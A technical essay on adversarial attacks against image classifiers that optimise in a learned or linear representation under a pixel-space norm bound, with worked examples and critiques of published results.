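# Adversarial attacks optimised in a learned representation under an input-space norm bound

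## Searching in a representation under a bound on the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied case is image classification, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Most attacks adjust the pixel values directly. A smaller family adjusts a different set of numbers, from which a second network or a fixed formula computes the pixels, but the finished image must still lie within a fixed distance of the original. Most of the technical difficulty of these attacks comes from searching in one space while the limit applies in another.

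### Norm bounds and feasible inputs

A program cannot directly test whether a person would notice a change to an image. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to limit the distance between the original and changed images to a budget, ε. The attacker looks for the input within distance ε of the original that maximises the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and minimises the loss for that label instead.

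An image consists of pixel values between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel at each position. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the difference δ = x′ − x holds the change in each value. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute change. A bound of 5/255 in this norm, an example from Xu, Tao and Zhang's *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, means that no value changes by more than 5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between x and x′.

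An ℓ2 bound lets the attacker concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels, whereas an ℓ∞ bound limits how much each pixel can change but not how many can change. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is stated. For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 12.

An input is feasible if it lies within the norm bound and all its values are in the valid range. Under ℓ∞, each value must therefore lie between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε).

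### Projected gradient descent

In the white-box setting, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of its gradient. This step takes little compute but underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability, according to the history of these attacks in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

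Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects the result after each one:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′)) )

Here L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point by the nearest feasible point. Under an ℓ∞ bound the projection only has to clip each pixel value into its own interval. Under an ℓ2 bound alone, it shortens δ to length ε whenever δ is longer. (The word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

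Much of PGD's authority comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. They found many separate local maxima with very similar loss values, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), and it is the natural baseline for any attack that searches outside input space.

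An attacker without the target model's weights has two main options. A query attack sends inputs to the target and learns from its outputs, which may be full scores or only the predicted label. A transfer attack computes the adversarial example on a substitute model, called the surrogate, and then tries it on the target.

### Encoders, decoders and the formal problem

A representation is another set of coordinates for the same data. It can be fixed, like the Fourier transform, which describes an image by its spatial frequencies, or learned, like an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together to compress and restore data. The encoder maps an input to its code, z, and the decoder, g, maps a code back to an input. Much of the literature calls the code a "latent" and the space of codes the "latent space". The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a common pattern for attacks in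 such spaces, in which the attacker encodes the original input, changes the code and decodes the result.

How accurately an image is reconstructed depends on the decoder's type. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (Yüksel, Stich and colleagues, 2021) contrasts normalizing flows with variational autoencoders (VAEs). Flows are invertible networks, so they encode and decode exactly, whereas VAEs do so only approximately and leave a reconstruction error. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a decoder, usually called the generator, but no built-in encoder, so an attacker must find an image's code by other means. When the code contains fewer numbers than the image, the decoder cannot produce most images. The set of images it can produce is called its range.

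With these pieces the problem reads:

maximise L(g(z)) over all codes z,

subject to ‖g(z) − x‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ g(z)ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

Roith and colleagues use a slightly more general form, in which a map applies a code to the original image, so the decoder may produce either a whole picture or only a change to be added to x. In the white-box setting, if the decoder is differentiable, the attacker can pass the loss gradient back through it as through any other layer. The projection is harder to carry over. PGD needs the nearest feasible image, which can be found under ℓ∞ by clipping. A direct counterpart would need the nearest code whose decoded image is feasible, but for a nonlinear decoder the set of codes that decode to feasible images usually has no simple shape.

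### A two-pixel example

An example small enough to solve by hand shows the parts at work. The image has two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), and the code is a single number z. The decoder is

g(z) = (0.5 + 0.5z, 0.5 + z²),

so the code z = 0 returns the original exactly. The budget is ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, and the loss is δ₁ + 2δ₂, where δ = g(z) − x = (0.5z, z²).

The first pixel stays within the budget only when z is between −0.2 and 0.2. The second stays within it when z is between about −0.316 and 0.316, so the first pixel sets the feasible interval. In terms of z, the loss is 0.5z + 2z². This curve bends upwards, so its maximum on the interval is at one of the ends. The loss is −0.02 at z = −0.2 and 0.18 at z = 0.2. The best feasible code is therefore z = 0.2, which decodes to the image (0.6, 0.54).

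An attacker who may set both pixels freely does better. Both changes raise the loss, so both go to their limit, and δ = (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. PGD reaches this image in one step of size 0.1. The missing 0.12 comes entirely from the second pixel, which the decoder moved by only 0.04 of the permitted 0.1. No code produces the image (0.6, 0.6), because the range of this decoder is a parabola that passes beside it. (The pixel search can never end up with the lower optimum, since every feasible decoded image is open to it as well.)

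The loss alone does not stop the search at 0.2, because its slope with respect to the code z, 0.5 + 4z, is positive at the starting point and grows from there. At z = 0.4 the loss is 0.52, but the image is (0.7, 0.66) and the first pixel has moved by twice the permitted amount.

### Why clipping the code does not enforce the bound

The attacker could copy PGD by keeping the code within a fixed distance of its starting value, but the right distance depends on the decoder, the original image and ε. Here, solving the pixel constraint gives a limit of 0.2. If the attacker instead reuses the pixel bound of 0.1 and clips z to the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, the best image is (0.55, 0.51) with a loss of 0.07, which is feasible but leaves much of the allowed perturbation unused. A limit of 0.3 admits (0.65, 0.59), which breaks the bound.

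The limit on the code does not carry over to other images, even with the same decoder. For the image (0.7, 0.66), whose code is 0.4, raising the code by 0.1 moves the second pixel by 0.09, whereas the same step from z = 0 moved it by 0.01. The feasible codes run from about 0.245 to 0.510, so the search can go down by 0.155 but up by only 0.110, and a symmetric limit of 0.2 would allow violations of the bound in both directions. An attacker could shrink the limit until every decoded image satisfies the bound, but this would leave some of the allowed perturbation unused for almost all other images.

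Realistic decoders have many code numbers that interact, so the attacker can rarely solve the constraint by hand. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) search over the codes of the VAE inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. They reject clipping the codes because it has "no principled correspondence" to an ℓ∞ limit on pixels. Xu, Tao and Zhang had the same problem inside a classifier. They first tried a fixed bound on the values of internal neurons and got very noisy images, because the same internal range can correspond to very different amounts of pixel change.

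### Three problems under similar names

Papers use "latent-space attack" and "feature-space attack" for problems that differ in what the attacker changes and where the limit applies. In the problem stated above, the attacker changes the code and the limit applies to the decoded image. *Latent Transfer Attack* addresses this problem with a pixel budget of 16/255. *AFLOW* (2023) also addresses it, by adjusting the code of a normalizing flow and then clipping the decoded image to the pixel budget.

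Activation attacks optimise pixels under a limit on pixel change, and only their objective uses a representation. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues choose one layer of a network and an image from the target class. They then adjust the pixels of the source image so that its activations at that layer approach those of the target image. The latent-space attack in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) maximises the distance between the codes of the original and altered images while keeping the pixel change within ε. Both attacks change the pixels directly rather than through a decoder, so ordinary pixel clipping is enough to enforce the limit.

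An attack's name doesn't reliably show which space it searches in. The title of *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) refers to the internal features of a diffusion model, but the attack updates pixels using PGD under an ℓ∞ budget.

In the remaining arrangement, the bound applies to the representation. Yüksel and colleagues maximise the classifier's loss over changes Δ to a flow's code, subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε. Under ℓ∞, clipping the code is the exact projection onto this constraint. The constraint keeps the change in code small but does not bound the pixel distance of the decoded image, which suits their aim of producing varied training data.

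*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents the pixel-bounded and code-bounded problems side by side, with budgets of 8/255 (about 0.031) for pixels and 0.02 for codes. These budgets are in different units, so the smaller number for codes does not make it the stricter limit. A bound on a representation can allow large pixel changes. In Xu, Tao and Zhang, whose final method bounds internal features, a sample image differs from its original by 58/255 in ℓ∞. A success rate under a code budget therefore can't be compared with a PGD result at 8/255 until the changes in the decoded images have been measured in pixels.

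### Reasons for searching this way

The simplest reason to search in a representation is to reduce the number of variables. Roith and colleagues point out that gradient-free methods struggle in high dimensions. In one ImageNet example, they search over a coarse perturbation of 50 × 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 numbers, instead of the full 150,528 pixel values.

Searching in fewer dimensions can also reduce the number of queries to the target model, which is the aim of *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Its method adds a change derived from the generator to the unmodified original image, because a search over decoded images could only reach images the decoder can produce.

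Shaar and colleagues argue that searching in a representation improves transfer. With the convolutional network ResNet-50 as surrogate, their attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs that the target misclassifies) averaged 86.5% on four vision transformers, against 72.8% for the best competing method. They credit the decoder, which favours smooth changes that different architectures respond to similarly. The advantage did not extend to the four unseen convolutional targets, where a competing attack, P2FA, scored higher every time. The algorithm also enforces the pixel budget only through a penalty, with no final clip, so some pixels may exceed it.

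Some defences are themselves generative models. Defense-GAN replaces each incoming image with an approximation from its own generator, which tends to remove pixel noise before the classifier sees it. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) broke it by searching over the generator's codes. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes this procedure as optimisation in the latent space under a norm constraint in the original space. Images produced by the generator pass through the defence almost unchanged. Defense-GAN may recover a slightly different code from the one the attacker chose, so the attack averages the loss over random noise added to the decoded image to keep it misclassified despite the difference.

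## Linear transforms, where the bound can be worked out exactly

When a decoder is linear, a given change in the code produces the same change in the input from any starting point. An attacker can then derive the limit on changes to the code analytically from the limit on changes to the input. The Fourier transform, the discrete cosine transform (DCT, the frequency transform used in JPEG compression) and principal component analysis all have linear decoders. Any smooth decoder is also almost linear over a short enough step, so part of the analysis applies to neural networks.

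### How a step in the code moves the input

The Jacobian, J, is the table of a decoder's slopes. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel value i changes with code number j, so a small change Δz in the code moves the decoded input by about JΔz. By the chain rule, the loss gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. A plain gradient step of size α in the code therefore moves the input by about

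α J Jᵀ ∇L,

where a plain step on the pixels would have moved it by α∇L. For a linear decoder the formula is exact.

Multiplying by JJᵀ can turn the step away from the pixel gradient, but to first order the step cannot lower the loss, because the loss changes by α‖Jᵀ∇L‖², which is never negative. This change can be zero even where the pixel gradient is large, if no change in the code moves the input along that gradient. Since J appears twice, the product also squares any ratio between the decoder's sensitivities in different directions. If the decoder responds ten times as strongly along one direction as along another, a pixel gradient of the same size produces a step a hundred times as long along the first.

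In the two-pixel example, the input gradient is (1, 2) everywhere, and the Jacobian at code z is the column (0.5, 2z). At z = 0, JJᵀ turns (1, 2) into (0.25, 0), so the first step hardly changes the second pixel, even though that pixel affects the loss twice as much as the first. At z = 0.2, the result is (0.65, 0.52), which is closer to the input gradient but still larger for the first pixel.

A learned decoder may do something similar with frequencies. Shaar and colleagues found that the spectrum of their attack's perturbations was far more concentrated near zero frequency than the spectra of pixel-space gradient attacks. JJᵀ would produce this pattern if their VAE decoder responded most strongly to code changes that alter the image smoothly. But we can't separate that effect from the rest of the attack using only the spectrum of the finished perturbations.

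An attacker can also reshape the gradient without a decoder. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), an attack on commercial models that process both images and text, passes the input gradient through a low-pass filter, which multiplies each frequency by a fixed weight. A plain gradient step on frequency coefficients, each rescaled by the square root of its weight, would change the image in exactly the same way.

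### Orthonormal transforms and the type of step

The basis vectors of an orthonormal transform have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If V is the matrix of such a transform, VVᵀ is the identity and drops out of the formula. Plain gradient ascent on the coefficients then follows the same path as plain gradient ascent on the pixels, so switching to an orthonormal Fourier or DCT basis doesn't help the attacker. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) gives a short proof of the general property, called rotation equivariance, which means that rotating the coordinates rotates the whole trajectory of gradient descent but doesn't otherwise change it.

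Most attacks don't take plain gradient steps. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and other attacks use Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove that sign steps and Adam are equivariant under permutations of the coordinates but not under rotations in general. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the axes to the squaring of gradient entries, since squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) explains the same dependence in terms of matrices, since Adam multiplies the gradient by a diagonal matrix, which treats each coordinate separately.

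The effect can be large. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a rotated version of its loss, Adam converged much more slowly than on the original loss. It was even slower than a variant of gradient descent that uses one adaptive step size for all coordinates. They optimised network weights, not images, but whether an update rule is equivariant does not depend on the function it optimises.

A 45° rotation of the two-pixel image shows what happens to an attack. Let the coefficients (c₁, c₂) decode to the change

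δ = ( (c₁ + c₂)/√2, (c₂ − c₁)/√2 ).

Here c₂ represents the change in overall brightness and c₁ the contrast between the two pixels. The input gradient (1, 2) becomes (−0.71, 2.12) in the coefficients, and a plain step along it decodes to a multiple of (1, 2). A sign step moves the coefficients along (−1, 1), which decodes to (0, 1.41), so only the second pixel changes. A sign step on the pixels would change both by the same amount.

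An attack that moves into a frequency basis and keeps its sign step changes both the coordinates and the direction of ascent. Xie and colleagues note that a sign step is the steepest step under a limit on how much each coordinate can change. Applied to frequency coefficients, it is the steepest step under a limit on each coefficient, but the attacker's limit applies to pixels.

### What a rotation does to the bound

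An orthonormal transform preserves Euclidean length, so ‖Vc‖₂ = ‖c‖₂. An ℓ2 budget of ε on the image is therefore also an ℓ2 budget of ε on the coefficients, and the attacker can enforce it by scaling c down. The attacker must still check in pixel space that the pixel values stay within their valid range.

The ℓ∞ ball is a cube whose faces are square to the pixel axes, and a rotation tilts it. Take ε = 1 for simple numbers. The coefficients (1, 1), each within the limit, decode to (√2, 0), where the first pixel exceeds the bound by 41%. The pixel limits are |c₁ + c₂| ≤ √2 and |c₂ − c₁| ≤ √2, which together amount to

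|c₁| + |c₂| ≤ √2.

This condition describes a diamond with a corner at √2 on each axis. Limiting each coefficient to 1 would wrongly admit the coefficients (1, 1), which lie outside the diamond, and reject (0, √2), which decodes to the feasible input change (1, 1).

With the running example's budget of 0.1, the best feasible change is the corner (0.1, 0.1), with a loss of 0.30. Its coefficients are (0, 0.141), so a limit of 0.1 on each coefficient excludes it. A search that clips each coefficient to 0.1 ends at (−0.1, 0.1) instead, which decodes to the input change (0, 0.141) with a loss of 0.28. The attacker therefore breaks the input bound and still does worse than ordinary PGD.

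The mismatch grows with the number of pixels. In one 224 × 224 colour channel, the lowest DCT coefficient is the sum of all the pixel changes divided by 224. Brightening every pixel by ε stays within the bound and changes this coefficient by 224ε. Conversely, coefficients that each stay within ε can add up to roughly 180ε at a single pixel. The only orthonormal transforms that map the cube onto itself are those that reorder the pixels or flip the signs of their changes. Singh notes that Adam is equivariant under these transforms.

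### Searching in a learned linear subspace

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of training images varies most. An attacker can keep the d leading directions as the orthonormal columns of a matrix V and search over images of the form x + Vc. Setting c = 0 gives the original image x, so there is no reconstruction error. With fewer directions than pixels, VVᵀ is no longer the identity, and it keeps only the part of the pixel gradient that lies in the span of these directions.

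The ℓ2 bound remains as simple as before, ‖c‖₂ ≤ ε. Under ℓ∞ every pixel value i contributes its own pair of limits:

max(−ε, −xᵢ) ≤ (Vc)ᵢ ≤ min(ε, 1 − xᵢ).

For 50 components and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this gives 301,056 linear constraints, which enclose a polytope in 50 dimensions. The polytope is convex and contains c = 0, so the attacker can always get back inside it, but not by simply clipping the coefficients. An exception is a representation in which each coefficient controls its own block of pixels. Each constraint then involves only one coefficient, so clipping each coefficient enforces the bound exactly.

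For a general V, an attacker whose step has left the polytope has three ways back:

- rescale c until the largest pixel change fits;
- solve a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem that finds the nearest c satisfying all the limits;
- clip the pixels and accept an image outside the subspace.

Two pixels are too few to tell these methods apart, so this example uses three, with ε = 0.1. In the subspace, the middle pixel's change is always the average of its neighbours' changes. Suppose a step has led to the change (0.14, 0.08, 0.02).

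| Correction | Resulting change | Within the bound? | In the subspace? | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale c | (0.100, 0.057, 0.014) | yes | yes | 0.046 |
| Quadratic programme | (0.100, 0.064, 0.028) | yes | yes | 0.044 |
| Clip the pixels | (0.100, 0.080, 0.020) | yes | no | 0.040 |
| Clip, then re-encode | (0.107, 0.067, 0.027) | no | yes | 0.037 |

Rescaling takes a single division, but one pixel over the bound is enough to shrink the whole perturbation, and in a large image the largest change may be many times the typical one. The quadratic programme gives the true projection within the subspace, but it has to be solved with hundreds of thousands of constraints after every step. Clipping takes little computation and always satisfies the bound, but it can move the perturbation out of the subspace. That matters if the image must pass through a defence that removes everything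 outside the subspace, but not if the attacker only wanted fewer variables.

The procedure in the last row of the table can fail, because re-encoding a clipped image can break the bound again. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) uses this procedure to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, after rescaling the coefficients to meet the norm bound. In most of its experiments the subspace is a random selection of pixels, for which re-encoding is harmless. If the directions mixed many pixels, re-encoding could push values out of the valid range again.

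### How far a budget can move a linear feature

If a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values with weights w, a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, pixel i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|, so the feature can move by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The perturbation ε·sign(w) reaches this limit if it keeps the pixels in their valid range. Under an ℓ2 bound of ε, the limit is ε‖w‖₂.

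The ℓ∞ result explains how imperceptible changes to individual pixels can add up to a large effect. If w has length 1, ‖w‖₁ is √n when w is spread evenly over all n pixels, and at most √k when w is nonzero on only k pixels. For the 28 × 28 handwritten digits in MNIST, an evenly spread feature can therefore change by up to 28ε, while one that uses 5% of the pixels can change by at most about 6ε.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use this limit for defence. They apply a linear classifier to PCA features and combine the two steps into a single set of pixel weights. If the classifier's margin (the distance of its score from the decision threshold) exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute values of these weights, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. They then test a small neural network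 with ordinary PCA and with a sparse version that keeps about 5% of the weights in each component. On MNIST, a one-step attack at ε = 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, while accuracy with sparse PCA stayed above 95%. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA.

Their guarantee is exact only for linear classifiers, and it assumes that sparsity does not shrink the margin, which they observed in practice but did not prove. By the ℓ1 argument, a single sparse feature also has no advantage under an ℓ2 bound, because an attack can move any feature of length 1 by up to ε. Steunou and colleagues still found a benefit under that bound, though a smaller one, so something else must contribute, perhaps how the features combine.

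The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who searches only a subspace. Godfrey and colleagues derive that if the subspace preserves the norm, the part of w inside it limits how far a linear feature can move. For a random selection of d out of n pixels, this distance falls on average to d/n of its full value under ℓ∞ and to √(d/n) under ℓ2. They tested the prediction with 16-step PGD on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (large ones). The attacks' success curves for different values of d nearly coincided once the budgets were rescaled by these factors. An attack on a random 5% of the pixels thus performs roughly like a full attack with 5% of the ℓ∞ budget, or 22% of the ℓ2 budget.

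A well-chosen subspace can do much better. If the attacker has the same number of variables, but each one sets the change for a block of 20 neighbouring pixels, every pixel can move by the full ε. The attacker then loses nothing compared with a full pixel search when the weights within each block share a sign, but achieves almost nothing when the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, because the effects largely cancel. The outcome depends on whether the directions in the representation match the directions the model is sensitive to.

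Godfrey and colleagues found that attacks with some standard step-size settings never reached the edge of the budget, so the effective ε was well below the stated one. They chose steps of ε/2 for 16-step ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, their formula gives steps of about 0.11ε on a full ImageNet image and longer ones in smaller subspaces. An attacker who reuses pixel-space settings after changing the representation may blame the representation for a weak attack when the steps were too short.

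### Attacks in the frequency domain

Most frequency-based attacks avoid the tilted cube by updating the pixels directly. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form of these attacks. The attacker applies a Fourier, cosine or wavelet transform to the current image, uses a mask to select or reweight certain frequencies, transforms the result back, and computes the loss gradient through all these steps. The transform affects only the direction of each step. The attacker still updates the pixels and projects onto a pixel-space norm ball as usual, so ordinary clipping enforces an ℓ∞ bound exactly.

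Kouni and colleagues object that such attacks do not solve any optimisation problem in which the transform appears, and that a pixel-space ball does not reflect the transform's geometry. This is a fair criticism of the theory behind the attacks, but the results are still valid because the finished images satisfy the stated pixel bound. Their own attack applies the constraint in the transform domain instead, so it gives up the simple pixel limit.

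The transform they chose is a Gabor frame. Its elements are short wave patterns, each with a position and a frequency, and there are more of them than there are pixels. An image therefore has many possible sets of coefficients, unlike in an orthonormal basis. If Ψ is the matrix that computes the coefficients, a perturbation δ has the coefficients Ψδ, and Kouni and colleagues limit their weighted size:

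δᵀMδ ≤ ε², with M = Ψ\*DΨ.

Here Ψ\* is the conjugate transpose of Ψ, and D is a diagonal matrix of weights. A frame element that overlaps heavily with the others gets a low weight, which keeps redundant elements from dominating the measured size. The constraint only allows coefficients that come from an actual perturbation, so the attacker can search over δ directly. The feasible set is an ellipsoid in pixel space.

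Each iteration takes the steepest step for this ellipsoid, which is proportional to M⁻¹∇L. This is another step of the JJᵀ kind, with M⁻¹ in place of JJᵀ, and it is longest in the directions that the constraint penalises least. If the result lies outside the ellipsoid, the attack replaces it by the nearest point inside,

(I + 2λM)⁻¹δ,

with λ chosen so that the point lies exactly on the surface. In the coordinates given by the ellipsoid's axes, this divides each component by 1 + 2λμ, where μ is the eigenvalue of M for that axis, so heavily penalised directions shrink most. The constraint value falls steadily as λ grows, and repeated halving of an interval finds the right λ quickly. A final clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

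Kouni and colleagues compared this attack with two others that work under an ℓ∞ bound. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks for testing robustness, and F-PGD is a Fourier-based version of PGD. The table gives the average success rate of examples made on one model and tried on another. The defended models come from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks. The first figure in each cell is for the base budget (4/255 on ImageNet, 8/255 on CIFAR-100), and the second is for twice that budget.

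| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary models | ImageNet, defended models | CIFAR-100, ordinary models | CIFAR-100, defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 74.5% / 75.4% | 63.4% / 63.5% | 96.5% / 96.9% | 85.1% / 83.8% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% / 44.0% | 30.9% / 41.6% | 90.1% / 89.6% | 44.4% / 64.9% |
| F-PGD | 32.8% / 42.7% | 32.1% / 39.7% | 74.2% / 77.6% | 46.0% / 58.5% |

The Gabor attack and AutoAttack had almost the same success rate on the model used to make the examples, so the Gabor attack's advantage appears mainly in transfer to other models. AutoAttack is a demanding baseline for white-box testing, but it was not designed for transfer, and the comparison includes no specialised transfer attack. In Kouni and colleagues' example images, the Gabor attack also scores slightly higher on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the original, but a handful of examples is weak evidence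 about the average.

### Matching budgets by volume

An ellipsoid and a cube have no common ε, so Kouni and colleagues made the two budgets equal by scaling the ellipsoid until its volume matched the cube's. They cite *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020), which matched ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks in the same way.

The simplest case is an ℓ2 ball. A cube that allows changes of up to ε in each of n pixel values has volume (2ε)ⁿ. For large n, a ball has the same volume when its radius is about √(2/(πe))·√n·ε, or 0.48ε√n. A perturbation on the surface of this ball has a root-mean-square change of about 0.48ε per pixel value. PGD under an ℓ∞ bound usually produces a larger root-mean-square change, because it pushes most pixel values to the edge of their permitted interval.

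However, an attacker who concentrates the perturbation in 1% of the pixel values can change each of them by 4.8ε. With ε = 4/255 and a 224 × 224 colour image, the radius is about 2.9, which is enough to change eight pixel values from 0 to 1.

Araujo and colleagues compared ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, with budgets of about 0.03 for ℓ∞ and 0.83 for ℓ2, chosen so that the two norm balls have equal volume. The ℓ2 attacks changed the most affected pixel value by 0.075 on average on an undefended model, and by 0.200 on a model trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ∞ attacks changed it by only 0.031, but their average ℓ2 distances were 1.40 or more. Each type of attack exceeded the other's budget, so neither can be considered the smaller perturbation.

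Two sets of equal volume can also have almost no overlap. Araujo and colleagues prove that the overlap between the ball and the cube vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. For CIFAR-sized images, their bound on the overlap is roughly 10⁻¹³ of the volume. Even a large overlap would not make two attacks comparable. In an experiment in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), most of the ℓ1 ball's volume lay inside the ℓ∞ ball, but none of the adversarial examples found under ℓ1 did. Attacks search for the few extreme points that raise the loss most, and volume does not reliably indicate where those points lie.

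An ellipsoid gives the attack even more freedom, because matching volumes fixes only the geometric mean of its axes. Doubling half of the axes and halving the rest leaves the volume unchanged but lets the attack move twice as far in half of the directions, so even the root-mean-square figure of 0.48ε is no longer a limit. The published settings suggest a very uneven ellipsoid. By the paper's definition, the ImageNet frame has only two frequencies along each image axis, zero and the fastest possible alternation between neighbouring pixels, and its window is as wide as the image. The constraint therefore tightly limits changes near those two frequencies but allows much larger changes at the frequencies in between.

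Kouni and colleagues do not report the largest or root-mean-square pixel changes in their finished images. When the budget doubled, AutoAttack gained about ten percentage points on ImageNet, while the Gabor attack gained less than one. That small gain is some indirect evidence that the original ellipsoid already allowed large pixel changes, though the attack may instead have reached the limit of what transfers between these models. The Gabor attack's lead of 41 points on ordinary ImageNet models could come from the Gabor geometry, from larger pixel changes, or from both. Clipping the pixel changes in the finished images to 4/255 and testing the images again would help separate these explanations.

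## Choosing a decoder and a starting point

With PCA, setting the coefficients to zero returns the original image exactly, but most learned decoders have no code that does this. The choice of decoder therefore determines which images the search can reach and how much of the norm budget remains when the search starts.

### Autoencoders and VAEs

An autoencoder supplies a starting code, z₀, in one pass through its encoder. Shaar and colleagues use the VAE of Stable Diffusion v1.5, which turns a 256 × 256 colour image into 4,096 numbers, one for every 48 pixel values.

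This compression loses detail because VAE training includes a term that limits how much information the code can carry about the image. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) deliberately tightens this limit to clean images that someone has altered to spoil a model's training. Most of the added perturbation then stays in the residual, x − g(z₀), rather than the reconstruction. This suggests that the range of a tightly limited VAE leaves out many of the fine pixel patterns that PGD would use. Shaar and colleagues likewise expect their attack to be weaker where the best perturbation needs fine, high-frequency changes.

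An attacker can widen the range of images they can reach by changing values deeper in the decoder. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, split the decoder in two and perturb the values passed between the halves. Splitting before the first layer gives an ordinary code search, and splitting after the last layer gives a pixel search. Even a small perturbation in the early layers can change what the image shows, while one in the late layers is close to pixel noise.

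Their MNIST results give some idea of what the restriction costs. Against an ordinary network, their untargeted attack needed a mean ℓ2 distance of 15.28, compared with 7.85 for C&W, a pixel attack that looks for the smallest successful change. Against a robust network the gap was narrower, at 22.78 to 17.36. (Some of the distances they report are larger than ℓ2 allows for 28 × 28 images with values from 0 to 1, so the order of these figures is safer to use than their ratio.)

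### GAN generators

A GAN generator usually has a code of a few hundred numbers or fewer, but no encoder. One way to find z₀ is to search by gradient for the code whose image is closest to x. *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that such a search can invert generators to arbitrary precision. This is possible for images the generator produced, because they have an exact code. A photograph usually has no exact code, so even a perfect search would find only the closest image the generator can produce.

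Another way is to train an inverter, a network that maps images to codes. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the two errors that this training reduces. The reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the copy generated from the inverter's code for it. The divergence error is the difference between a random code and the code that the inverter recovers from the image it generates.

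The two methods can be combined. *Invert and Defend* (2019) starts the search from an inverter's estimate. Its sample reconstructions of small photographs and faces match the content of the originals more consistently than those from Defense-GAN's direct search. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) also starts from a network's estimate, but then learns small corrections to the generator's early layers, penalising their squared size. With these corrections, the generator can reproduce details it could not produce from any code alone, but if the attacker keeps them, the starting image may lie outside the generator's ordinary range.

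### Normalizing flows

A flow's code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so using one doesn't reduce the number of variables to search over. Its advantage is that every image has a code that in theory decodes to it exactly.

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, tested whether this holds on a computer. They trained Glow, a widely used flow, on CIFAR-10, then used it to encode and decode images. The mean ℓ2 error on CIFAR-10 was a negligible 0.000063. But the error was infinite for 38.9% of images from tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and for every image of random noise.

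Glow's affine coupling layers cause this. Each layer multiplies half of the values by factors computed from the other half, and the decoder divides by the same factors. If a factor is 0.1, decoding multiplies any rounding error by ten. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, so roughly eight such layers in a row can make the error as large as the value.

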